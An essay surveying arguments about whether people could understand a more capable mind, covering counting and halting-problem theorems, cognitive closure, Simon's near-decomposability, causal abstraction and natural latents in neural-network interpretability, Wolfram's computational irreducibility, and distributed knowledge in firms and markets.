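*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) gave an earlier, shorter argument that treats every mind as a program. A human mind can be in only a finite number of states, but there is no upper limit on the number of states a program can have, so some minds have far more states than ours. Yampolskiy appealed to the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share one) and concluded that we can never fully understand those minds.

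A small example shows what this proves. Suppose a machine has three internal switches, and so eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7. Every second it moves to the next number, returning to 0 after 7. A lamp on the front is lit whenever the number is even, and a bell rings at 7. An observer has only two switches in her head, and so four states. She can't keep a complete copy of the machine, because at least two of its states would have to share one of hers. If 3 and 7 share a state, for example, she can't tell from her own state whether the bell is about to ring.

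She can still understand the lamp completely. She needs to track only two states, "lit" and "unlit", and switch between them every second. The lamp's behaviour depends on one fact about the machine, whether its number is even, which a smaller mind can easily hold. The pigeonhole principle rules out a copy that keeps every difference between states, but not a model that keeps only the differences that matter for a given question.

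If she is allowed to look at the lamp, she can also predict the bell. She uses her four states to count pairs of numbers (0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7), and moves to the next pair each time the lamp comes on. When she is on the last pair and the lamp is lit, the number must be 6, so the bell will ring in one second. The lamp serves as her third switch. People constantly use notes, dials and screens this way, so a fair count of the states available to someone studying a machine has to include these aids as well as her brain. A machine could still have more states than she can track with them, but the limit is much higher than it would be for her brain alone.

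The number of states is also a poor measure of how hard a mind is to understand. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy imagines repeatedly copying a mind and adding one to its favourite number. By this measure, the minds we can never fully understand include a copy of your neighbour whose favourite number is too long for any human to remember. You couldn't recite the number, but otherwise you would know him as well as you do now. Conversely, a machine with few states may be hard to predict if it is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what it does without running every step.

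Later in the same paper, Yampolskiy gives a definition that avoids the problem. By this definition, anyone who can forecast another mind's responses very accurately understands how it functions. The counting argument does not rule this out, because high accuracy is less than perfect accuracy.

### A program built to prove its examiner wrong

*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains a theorem that Arthur Charlesworth, a mathematician at the University of Richmond, first published in 2006. The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It concerns a game in which two players read a computer program and decide whether it will stop or run for ever.

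Working out whether a program will ever stop can be as hard as proving a major theorem. A program of under two dozen lines can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. Knowing that this program runs forever means knowing that the theorem is true, which took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly answer every question of this kind, a result known as the unsolvability of the halting problem.

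Suppose the game's two players are an agent A and a piece of software S. In Charlesworth's model, an agent is anything whose answers can be coded as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, so A could be a person, a robot or a committee, and it may make mistakes. According to the theorem, if A can prove certain facts about when S answers correctly, A can also prove that S lacks A's ability at the game.

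The idea behind the proof is that A can write a program, CheckMate, that contains a copy of S. CheckMate runs S on CheckMate's own text to determine whether CheckMate stops. If S answers that CheckMate stops, CheckMate loops for ever. If S answers that CheckMate runs for ever, CheckMate stops. If S never answers, CheckMate waits for ever. S therefore never gives the right answer, but A, who can prove what S does here, can work out the right answer and prove it. Charlesworth warns that this informal version is not rigorous, because it relies on an undefined notion of what humans can prove. In the theorem, every proof must be a formal one in a system that extends Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

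Suppose that S is a perfect simulation of A. S plays exactly as well as A, so A cannot correctly prove that S plays worse. The theorem then implies that A cannot prove all the required facts about S. "Self-comprehensibility" fails in the sense that an agent cannot make a certain set of correct deductions about software that accurately simulates it. The conclusion that nobody can fully understand themselves also depends on what Charlesworth calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding something in the physical world requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Most people don't mean this when they say they understand a friend, and Charlesworth takes no position on the thesis.

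The required deductions are also very demanding. Read literally, the requirement is that A can prove, for every program, whether S answers wrongly about it. Consider a one-line S that answers "it stops" to everything. To prove when S is wrong, A would have to settle whether each program stops, which nobody can do from any ordinary list of axioms. By this standard, even a one-line program is beyond comprehension. Charlesworth says the requirement could be greatly reduced, and his proof uses only the trap program. But under the smaller requirement, A's failure to understand its simulation may consist only of failing a single question that someone designed for A to fail.

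A follow-up paper, *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019), drops the requirement. It proves that for any agent, either no program can accurately simulate the agent's answers, or there is a specific question about whether a program stops that the agent cannot answer correctly. An everyday version is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If a woman answers "no", the right answer is "yes", and if she answers "yes", the right answer is "no". Her husband, listening, can easily give the right answer. She is not less intelligent than he is, and a far greater mind would also be unable to correctly answer such a question about itself.

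Charlesworth applies this to any finite group of people working without outside help, so shared understanding has the same gap. If the group brings in another person or a computer, the larger group may be able to answer the old question, but there will be a new one it can't answer. The theorem covers software that simulates the group itself. He says only that it "might not be surprising" if the group could not understand an AI superior to it.

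Yampolskiy cites Charlesworth's theorem to support incomprehensibility, and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. This goes too far, since a machine that failed to understand one part of its thinking could still explain much of the rest, and other observers could examine the part it missed. The theorem may yet lead to something broader. Charlesworth points out that Gödel's result also seemed at first to concern only odd statements about a logical system itself, until mathematicians found ordinary conjectures that the standard axioms cannot settle. But he calls his own theorem "limited in scope", and he has no corresponding result about people studying a greater mind.

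### Rats, primes and consciousness

Colin McGinn argues that there are concepts human beings cannot form, however much time and memory they have. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he called a mind cognitively closed to anything that its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand. Noam Chomsky, who holds a similar view, has used the example of a rat that can learn some patterns of turns in a maze. No training will get the rat through a maze that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork, because it cannot acquire the concept of a prime.

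McGinn argued that people are in this position with respect to how brains produce consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain produces it, and considered how we might discover that property. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but reveals nothing about the brain. When we observe the brain, we find only physical things arranged in space, and the theories we infer from such observations introduce only more concepts of the same kind. Neither method connects the brain to experience, so he concluded that we cannot understand the link, though a differently built mind might find it easy.

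McGinn's argument has a gap because he needs to show why no future concept could connect brains with experience, but he mostly generalises from the kinds of concept we have now. Scientists often explain what they observe with concepts that look nothing like it, as when they explained the colours of heated gases by the energy levels of atoms.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor the answer, so it isn't puzzled, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness and say what puzzles them about it. He also argued that people can in principle understand any grammatical English sentence, of which there are infinitely many. The best statement of the solution is therefore among the possible books written in short English sentences, and Dennett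 saw no reason why we should be unable to understand that book.

The point about questions is good evidence against the analogy, but it is not decisive, since people may pose a question in terms that prevent them from ever answering it. The point about books is weaker. Someone can understand every sentence of a proof and still not see why it works, like the clerk with his card. And even the best book written in short English sentences might be a bad one, if English lacks the words it needs and the author cannot define new ones.

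*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) rejects the view, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that people are born with nearly all their basic concepts. Yet it argues that no mind can increase its expressive power, meaning the range of concepts it could ever represent, by learning or in any other way. This limit need not amount to closure, because a fixed range may still be very wide. If human minds are universal computers, as Deutsch and many others have suggested, McGinn's missing concept would have to be something that no computation can capture, or something we could represent but will never find. The paper's argument leaves the second possibility open, because being able to represent a concept doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it.

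If closure exists, it could have practical effects on our dealings with machines. Suppose an AI uses brain scans to classify unresponsive patients as conscious or unconscious. Some of them later recover and report what they heard, and the AI proves to have been right each time. Doctors could learn to rely on it. But if its reasons depended on McGinn's property, doctors could not follow them at any level of detail, and they would have no way to judge its classification of a kind of patient who never recovers.

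### A mind with no self at the centre

In his 2012 essay *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, asked what it could mean for a mind to be superior to ours in kind, and not just faster or better informed. People normally think of themselves as separate from the world they observe. Shanahan argued that this division between subject and object is built into human cognition and is one of its fundamental limitations. An AI without our biological inheritance might not have it.

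*Satori* is the Zen word for awakening. On his web page *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan calls the paper a "speculative essay" and connects it to Ludwig Wittgenstein and to the Buddhist thinkers Nagarjuna and Dogen, who he thinks point towards a state in which people set such distinctions aside. This suggests the best reply to him, which is that Nagarjuna and Dogen were human. If they could overcome the division, or even describe how to, a mind without it would not be wholly foreign to us. Someone could answer that monks need decades of practice to briefly reach what the machine would have all the time, but that again makes understanding the machine difficult rather than impossible.

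Today's AI systems already strain the ordinary idea of a self. A single language model may hold thousands of conversations at once, none of which has access to the others, and each is suspended whenever its user stops typing. It is unclear what "I" refers to in any of them. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, tried to work out what consciousness could be like for such an entity, and found that the attempt "stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point". Engineers can explain how the conversations run and why they share no memory, but nobody can imagine what it is like to be the thing that has them, if being that thing is like anything.

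People could still make wrong predictions about a machine with no sense of self. They might expect it to resist being switched off, for example, because they would resist in its place. After a few wrong predictions, they could drop that assumption and try another, as biologists do with ants, whose workers will die for the colony.

### Where the threats fall

The arguments that come with proofs apply only to whole understanding. Yampolskiy's compression argument and the counting argument both concern accounts that leave nothing out, whereas a useful abstraction omits nearly all the detail. Charlesworth's theorem also concerns complete mastery, and only of software that simulates the people trying to understand it. People don't wholly understand even washing machines, so these results rule out little that people could otherwise have achieved.

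Closure would threaten both whole understanding and understanding at a level. If a machine's behaviour depended on a concept that people cannot form, every abstraction detailed enough to include that concept would be out of reach, though people might still manage with a coarser one. Yampolskiy's barrier to human intelligence, if it exists, would have the same effect. But neither he nor McGinn has shown that any such concept would matter to what a greater mind does. Shanahan's suggestion mainly affects one familiar level, where people explain behaviour by what somebody wants for himself, and would leave other levels available.

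## How abstraction simplifies a complex system, and when it cannot

A description can leave out nearly everything about a system and still be enough for its user's purpose. Half a litre of air in an engine cylinder, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, contains about 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. Even if we ignore their rotation, each molecule needs six numbers to describe its position and velocity, and these numbers change faster than anyone could write them down. An engine designer uses three numbers for the whole volume of air instead: pressure, volume and temperature. If a piston slowly halves the volume while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

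This works because pressure is the combined push of an enormous number of collisions. Fast and slow molecules average out, and the engine would run the same if two of them swapped places. She can't use the three numbers to predict where any one molecule will be a second later, but she never needs to.

Unlike the particles of a gas, the parts of a mind do different jobs, so averaging them might destroy whatever makes it a mind, as averaging the letters of a novel would destroy the plot. To understand a more capable mind through abstractions, people would need some other way to leave out detail.

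### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, began with the example of a thin gas, in which the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together. For many purposes, a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone, and Simon called such a system decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules start to matter, but at first they remain weak. The system is then nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

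Simon's main example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In a small version with two rooms of two cubicles each, the cubicles in the first room might start at 10 and 30 degrees, and those in the second at 22 and 38. A few hours later, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 30. After several days, the whole building is at about 25.

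This illustrates two general results. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, so someone can predict the temperatures in one room for the first few hours without knowing anything about the next room. In the long run, each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours. If the first room's cubicles had started at 15 and 25 degrees instead, the second room would have cooled in almost the same way, because the first room's average would have been the same.

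An abstraction of a nearly decomposable system can therefore keep the differences between the parts and drop most of what happens inside them. Simon thought this was a major reason people can understand complex systems at all. A historian can study the relations between two countries without tracing how each citizen of one affects each citizen of the other.

Most systems that a mathematician could write down lack this property, but Simon argued that it is common in nature and society. He noted some awkward cases. Consumers buy from nearly every industry, so they are a part of the economy with strong links to most other parts. Nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so closely linked parts of a brain need not lie side by side. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, recalled that the idea of hierarchy had been challenged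 once people applied complexity theory to social systems and organisations.

Simon also warned that complex systems without such a structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the world may look nearly decomposable only because we fail to notice the parts that are not. Simon declined to settle the question, but he had an argument that the structure is real.

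### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make fine watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the subassembly he was working on. For each watch, he completes 100 small assemblies, ten larger ones and a final one, 111 in all.

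Let p be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part, and let E<sub>n</sub> be the number of steps he needs, on average, to complete an assembly of n parts. To complete it, he first has to reach n − 1 parts and then take one more step. With probability p the phone rings during that step, and he is back at the beginning. So

E<sub>n</sub> = E<sub>n−1</sub> + 1 + pE<sub>n</sub>,

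and, since an assembly of no parts takes no steps, this gives

E<sub>n</sub> = ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / p.

If p is 1 per cent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to put together his 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, or about 1,170 steps for all 111 assemblies. At one step a minute, day and night, Tempus would take more than four years to make a watch and Hora less than twenty hours.

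The ratio is about 2,000, whereas Simon estimated 4,000. He multiplied three rough ratios, for the number of assemblies, the number of attempts at each, and the work lost when the phone rings. His estimate is too high mainly because he counted about five steps for each of Hora's attempts, even though a successful one takes ten. The error doesn't affect his point, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously when applying the story to evolution.

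The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If p is 0.1 per cent, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, a difference that probably wouldn't put Tempus out of business. The argument is strong only where unfinished work is fragile and interruptions are frequent. Simon thought these conditions held early in the history of life. Molecules that drift together soon separate unless they have formed something stable, so complex organisms had time to evolve only if they were built from stable parts.

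### Minds that nobody assembles

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights, which all exist from the start with more or less random values. Training adjusts these weights together rather than assembling the network part by part. A program measures the network's errors on some examples, changes every weight slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. If the power fails, engineers reload the last saved copy. Tempus would have prospered under these conditions, so we can't infer from his failure whether training produces minds with separable parts.

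Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion tries, on average, to open it. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries on average. Training also provides something like clicks, because it shows whether to raise or lower each weight.

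The burglar's clicks help because the correct setting of each dial doesn't depend on the other nine, but training works even though the best direction to move one weight depends on the current values of the others. So training can find a good solution in which everything depends on everything else.

Trained minds might still have separable parts because the world they learn about has them. Simon suggested that most things in the world are only weakly connected with most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis". A mind that has learned both French verbs and plumbing rarely needs one to deal with the other, so it might keep them fairly separate. This is plausible, but Simon's argument doesn't prove it, and a mind with limited room might instead use the same components for both.

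Researchers therefore have to examine a particular trained mind to find out whether it is nearly decomposable. To do this, they need a way to tell a true simplification of a network from an explanation that merely fits its behaviour.

### Intervening and simplifying in either order

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a test for whether a simpler description of a system is a causal abstraction of it. The test uses a rule that matches each detailed state of the system to a simple one. We can then find out the effect of an intervention in two ways. We can intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and simplify the result, or we can simplify first and make the corresponding intervention in the simple description. The description passes the test if both ways always give the same answer.

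In symbols, the condition is

τ(Solve(M<sub>I</sub>)) = Solve(M*<sub>ω(I)</sub>).

Here M is the detailed model, M* is the simple one and I is an intervention on M. "Solve" gives the values that a model's variables take, τ simplifies them, and ω translates the intervention into the simple model's terms.

For example, in a small circuit, two switches each set their own wire to 0 or 5 volts, and a chip lights a lamp if the two voltages add up to more than 7. The simple description calls a wire "on" if it is above 2.5 volts and "off" otherwise, and its one rule is that the lamp is lit when both wires are on. Suppose the first switch is on and the second is off, so the lamp is dark. If someone then uses a battery to hold the second wire at 5 volts, the voltages add up to 10 and the lamp lights, which we simplify to "on, on, lit". We get the same result if we start from the simple description,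 "on, off, dark", change the second wire to "on", and apply the rule.

The simple description fails for some interventions. If somebody holds both wires at 3 volts, both count as on, so the simple description predicts a lit lamp, but the voltages add up to only 6 and the lamp stays dark. "Both wires on" is a correct abstraction of this circuit only when each wire carries 0 or 5 volts. Someone who had only watched the circuit in normal use would have had no reason to suspect this.

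The test requires more than accurate predictions. If the second switch has always been on, an observer may conclude that the lamp copies the first switch. His predictions have all been right, but his description fails when someone turns off the second switch. Similarly, a description of a greater mind may fit its past behaviour but fail in a new situation.

Geiger and colleagues also give an example closer to a neural network. Their circuit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. It first computes two middle values, each a mix of both inputs. These are the coordinates you get if you plot the inputs as a point on a graph and then turn the axes by 20 degrees. When only the first input is 1, the middle values are 0.94 and −0.34. When only the second is 1, they are 0.34 and 0.94, and when both are 1, they are 1.28 and 0.60.

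A researcher who studied the middle values separately would think the inputs could not be separated. If she turns the axes back, she finds a separate copy of each input. To switch off the copy of the first input when both are on, she has to change both middle values, from 1.28 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.94. The output then drops to 0, as expected from the simple description. If she changes only the first value to 0.34, the two copies become 0.12 and 0.68, which match no state in the simple description.

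Whether a system is nearly decomposable can depend on what we count as its parts. Geiger and colleagues say that concepts in neural networks are typically spread over overlapping groups of neurons, which makes single neurons a poor choice of parts. They also point out that researchers can measure and change every internal value of an AI system exactly, a great advantage over studying brains or economies.

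Large networks seldom pass the test perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), research on them in effect aims for approximate causal abstraction, in which the two routes need only agree closely enough. This is reasonable, but researchers must then decide how much disagreement to accept.

### Putting the answer in the codebook

A more fundamental criticism concerns the rule that translates between the network and the simple description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complex this rule can be, then under fairly weak assumptions any neural network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task.

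They also did this in practice, using a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They took models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and trained an elaborate translation between a model's internal values and an algorithm for the task. Then they copied internal values from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. It did 100 per cent of the time. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task.

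This is possible because a random network scrambles its input but generally doesn't destroy it. A sufficiently powerful translation can unscramble the sentence, compute the answer, and set the network's internal values to produce that answer. The computation that solves the problem is then in the translation rather than the network.

Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, and most allow only linear ones, such as the turned axes in the circuit above. But there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which this restriction would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a translation in return for greater accuracy.

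One of their results suggests a partial solution. As training progressed, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler. A random network and a trained one may both match the algorithm, but the trained one needs a simpler translation. The complexity of the translation is therefore evidence about what the network has learned, even if nobody yet knows how to weigh it. This complexity also matters to anyone who hopes to understand a greater mind, because a translation that people cannot follow leaves them with both the mind and the translation to explain.

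### When one mind's concepts must be present in another's

Causal abstraction starts from a description that someone has already proposed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask when one mind can be sure, without looking inside another mind, that the other has what it needs to express the first mind's concepts. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures.

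A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself one of them. Suppose that a factory dyes each pair of gloves either red or blue, and that every glove also has its own random flaws. Someone observes the left glove and then the right. The colour of the pair is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know the colour, the left glove tells you nothing more about the right one.
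- **Redundancy.** You can work out the colour from either glove alone.

The temperature of a gas is another example. You can estimate it well from a small region of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the exact motions in one region from those in a distant one. The number of flaws in the left glove, by contrast, is not natural, because you can't work it out by examining the right glove.

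Now suppose that Alice thinks about gloves in terms of colour and Bob does not. They make the same predictions about the two gloves, and Bob has his own latent that fully explains what connects them, such as which of forty numbered batches of dye the factory used. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, so anyone who knows the batch can work out the colour. Each glove reveals the colour by itself, so if Bob's latent left the colour open, it would not explain why the gloves match.

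Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could choose an odd latent, such as a complete description of the left glove. This meets the requirement trivially, because once he knows everything about the left glove, he can't learn anything new about the right one by looking at the left again. For the guarantee to hold whatever Bob chooses, he must therefore be able to work out Alice's concept from the left glove alone and, by the same reasoning, from the right glove alone.

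The conditions need not hold exactly. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing one result leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

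If Alice is human and Bob is a machine, the result is encouraging because it means that people's natural concepts can be recovered from the machine's model. But it doesn't guarantee that people have the materials for the machine's concepts. The colour of a pair of gloves, for example, doesn't reveal their batch number, which Bob might need for something else, perhaps because one batch fades in the sun. People get that guarantee only when the machine's concepts are themselves natural latents, and an alien concept presumably would not be.

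The theorem also has demanding assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. The two minds must also agree on how to divide what they observe and make the same predictions about it. These assumptions are reasonable for gloves, but a much more capable mind would be interesting largely because it predicted things that we could not. The theorem can still apply, but only to matters that both minds predict equally well.

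Saying that Bob's latent "determines" Alice's is also a weak claim. It means only that some function maps his latent to hers, and that function may be as complicated as the translations Sutter and colleagues used on random networks. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only in principle, and say that the two minds still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to what.

They also suggest that very different minds will tend to use natural latents when these exist, because a natural latent is the least a mind must remember about one part of the world to predict another. Partly for this reason, they expect minds in the same environment to arrive at similar concepts, and they cite measured similarities between neural networks as evidence that this happens. But they offer this reasoning as intuition, and their theorems do not show that any actual mind, human or artificial,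 will settle on these concepts.

### A rule without a shortcut

Simon also explained that a long pattern may be simple because it follows a short rule. He gave the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, in which each number is two more than the last. The rule also lets anyone work out that the millionth number is 1,999,999 without writing down the ones before it.

Some short rules have no such shortcut, as far as anyone knows. One is Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram began to study in the 1980s. It starts with a row of white cells that has a single black cell in the middle, and produces one new row after another. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when the other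 two are both white.

A child could follow this rule, but nobody has found a pattern in the middle column, which begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. To learn the colour of the column's millionth cell, people run the rule a million times. Wolfram calls this need to run every step computational irreducibility. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut, and this is usually very hard to prove for a particular system.

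Other parts of the same pattern are easy to predict. The pattern spreads one cell to the left with each new row. If the starting row is row 0, then from row 2 on, the fourth cell from the left edge is white in even rows and black in odd ones. The rule makes this cell change color every row because the second cell from the edge is always black and the third is always white. So we can tell that the fourth cell in row one million is white without computing the rows before it.

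Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets" of computational reducibility. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he claims that any irreducible system must contain infinitely many of them, and that brains work by exploiting them. A brain has to turn a great deal of sensory information into a few decisions quickly, so it cannot simulate the world step by step. It uses pockets to predict outcomes directly, and Wolfram thinks of concepts as labels for these pockets. The concept of a rock, for example, lets people predict that many objects that look different will behave in much the same way.

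Irreducibility limits greater minds too. If a process has no shortcut, a larger brain can't skip ahead in it, and a machine that runs twice as fast gets through only twice as many steps in the same time. Wolfram's "Principle of Computational Equivalence" is the broader conjecture that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. Many examples support it, but it has not been proved in general. His essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* applies the principle to the weather, which by this standard is as sophisticated as a human mind. This comparison stretches the word "intelligence" a long way, since the weather has no goals that anyone has identified.

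### What a larger brain would add

Wolfram suggests that larger brains, even if they cannot overcome irreducibility, could make use of more pockets of reducibility, and so have more concepts. He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and wonders whether a larger brain might manage millions. Neural networks may already contain millions of what he calls "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any human language. He leaves open whether these are useful ideas or just by-products of how a particular network compresses its data.

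A larger brain would probably also have more working memory, so it could handle sentences with more nested clauses. It might connect fields that no single person has time to learn, which Wolfram considers one way it could be fundamentally beyond us. And it could control more things at once. Wolfram gives the example of quadcopters. People could fly helicopters, but they never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers could adjust the four rotors for them. The controller gives the pilot an abstraction that suits her brain, in which she just decides where the machine should go.

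Wolfram thinks a larger brain could "presumably" give us a rough explanation of its thoughts that we would understand, as adults do for a child of five. But he also compares our position to that of a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy and catching only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". These predictions are very different, because the dog doesn't get even a simplified account of the subject.

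His best reason for optimism is his own experience of learning abstract ideas. He says most higher abstractions "don't feel as if they're 'structurally different' once one understands them". In his company's programming language, for instance, some operations act on other operations rather than on data. Users typically work with specific cases for months or years before the general idea makes sense, and they usually have to learn one level at a time. Once they understand it, they reason about it much as they did about simpler things. If this continues at higher levels, learning the ideas of a greater mind might take us a long time but not require a different kind of thinking.

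The evidence for this is thin. It is Wolfram's impression of the abstractions he has managed to learn, so it leaves out any that were too different for him to learn. He also mentions exceptions. Discovering that very simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour shocked him and changed how he thought about everything else. He suspects that no mind that works like a brain, however large, could understand combinators, a century-old system in which even addition becomes a tangle of abstract symbols. He guesses that higher abstraction takes both education and a better brain.

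Much of the essay is conjecture of this kind, and Wolfram often signals it with words like "presumably" and "I suspect". No one has measured how the number of concepts grows with the size of a brain, or shown that concepts correspond to pockets in any precise sense. Even if his claim that there are infinitely many pockets were proved, they might not include the ones people need, just as the infinitely many even numbers do not include seven. In Rule 30, anyone can predict the fourth cell from the left edge for ever without being able to predict the middle column. People might likewise find many reliable shortcuts for predicting a greater mind, but none that told them whether it would keep a promise.

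## Aircraft, software and proofs that no one person understands

Damien Sullivan made his remark about the Boeing 747 to argue that greater minds would be less of a novelty than Vinge expected. His post, "Singularity: been there, done that", is in Finney and colleagues' selection, and in it he said the same of Microsoft's spreadsheet program, Excel. Companies make both products, so he concluded that we can already create superintelligences, namely firms, which produce things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". A chief executive is only human, but her decisions draw on far more prior work than any one person could do.

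Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives and perhaps to change what it means to be human. The links might also make organisations more efficient, with cheaper training and more reliable colleagues. But he thought that "above the human level not much would change", because linked minds would cooperate by the same type of process that Western economies already use. In terms of superhuman achievements, he thought the singularity had already happened, or that we are living in it, because of language, money, writing and law.

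Whether the makers of a 747 understand it together depends on how they divide the work.

### Building an aircraft in pieces

By Boeing's count, a 747 has about six million parts, half of them fasteners. If a hundred specialists each had to work out how their job affected everyone else's, they would have 4,950 pairs of jobs to consider. They avoid most of this by agreeing on interfaces, which specify what may pass between parts. The interface between an engine and a wing covers where the bolts go, how much weight and thrust the mounting must bear, and what fuel, power and signals cross it. Within those limits, the engine's designers can reshape a blade without telling the wing's designers. Airlines buying the 747-400, a version from the late 1980s, could choose engines from three manufacturers.

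This works only if the aircraft is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts affect each other in few important ways beyond those the interfaces specify. Standards let people who have never dealt with each other make parts that fit together. A mechanic can replace a bolt with one from a factory he has never heard of, because both factories follow the same specification for thread and strength.

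Tests let people rely on a part without knowing how it works. An engine maker has to show that its engine can cope with birds, usually by firing dead ones into it while it runs. A regulator can judge the result without knowing how to cast a turbine blade. But a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try, so when conditions change, it is a poor substitute for understanding.

An aircraft's makers can come close to shared understanding if they have good interfaces and tests. Some understand the pumps, some the wiring, and others specialise in how the pieces fit together. This last group is essential, but much of the economy has no such group.

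### The price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived. One of his examples is a shipper who makes his living by filling ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. Hayek, an economist arguing against central planning, thought no central office could collect such knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to ignore small differences that matter for a particular decision.

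His solution was the price system. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, so a company that makes cans uses less tin or switches to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises too, and its other users economise. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know what happened to the tin. Hayek thought the most significant fact about the system was "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly.

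*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) makes a similar argument in the form of a pencil's autobiography. The pencil claims that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make it. Its cedar comes from California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon and its clay from Mississippi, and its eraser contains pumice from Italy. The president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the necessary knowledge, and no "master mind" directs the rest. Read reaches this conclusion partly by including even the people who grew the loggers' coffee, and by that standard nobody knows how to make a sandwich. But he is right that no one oversees the whole process.

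Both essays are good evidence that people can cooperate without understanding what they are part of, but poor evidence that they can share an understanding of it. In Hayek's market, prices make it unnecessary for anyone to understand how the parts connect. A can maker who sees the price of tin double knows what to do, but he can't explain the rise or say whether it will last. If a greater mind took over tin mining, he could probably keep buying tin from it at a profit while knowing no more about its plans than he knows about the mine today.

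### Longer training and narrower experts

Dividing up knowledge also seems to be getting harder. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, started from the fact that nobody is born with the knowledge earlier generations accumulated. As this knowledge grows, inventors must either study longer or learn a smaller share of it and work with others who know the rest.

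Jones examined 2.1 million patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. People who patented alone became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to change technical field from one patent to the next, which Jones used as a measure of specialisation.

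The age figures are the weakest. Patents don't give inventors' dates of birth, so Jones looked up names and postcodes on a website of birthdays. He found a unique match for about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. Team size is easier to count, and it rose in all 36 technical categories he studied and for every type of patent owner. Some of that rise may have occurred because companies became more willing to name junior colleagues as inventors.

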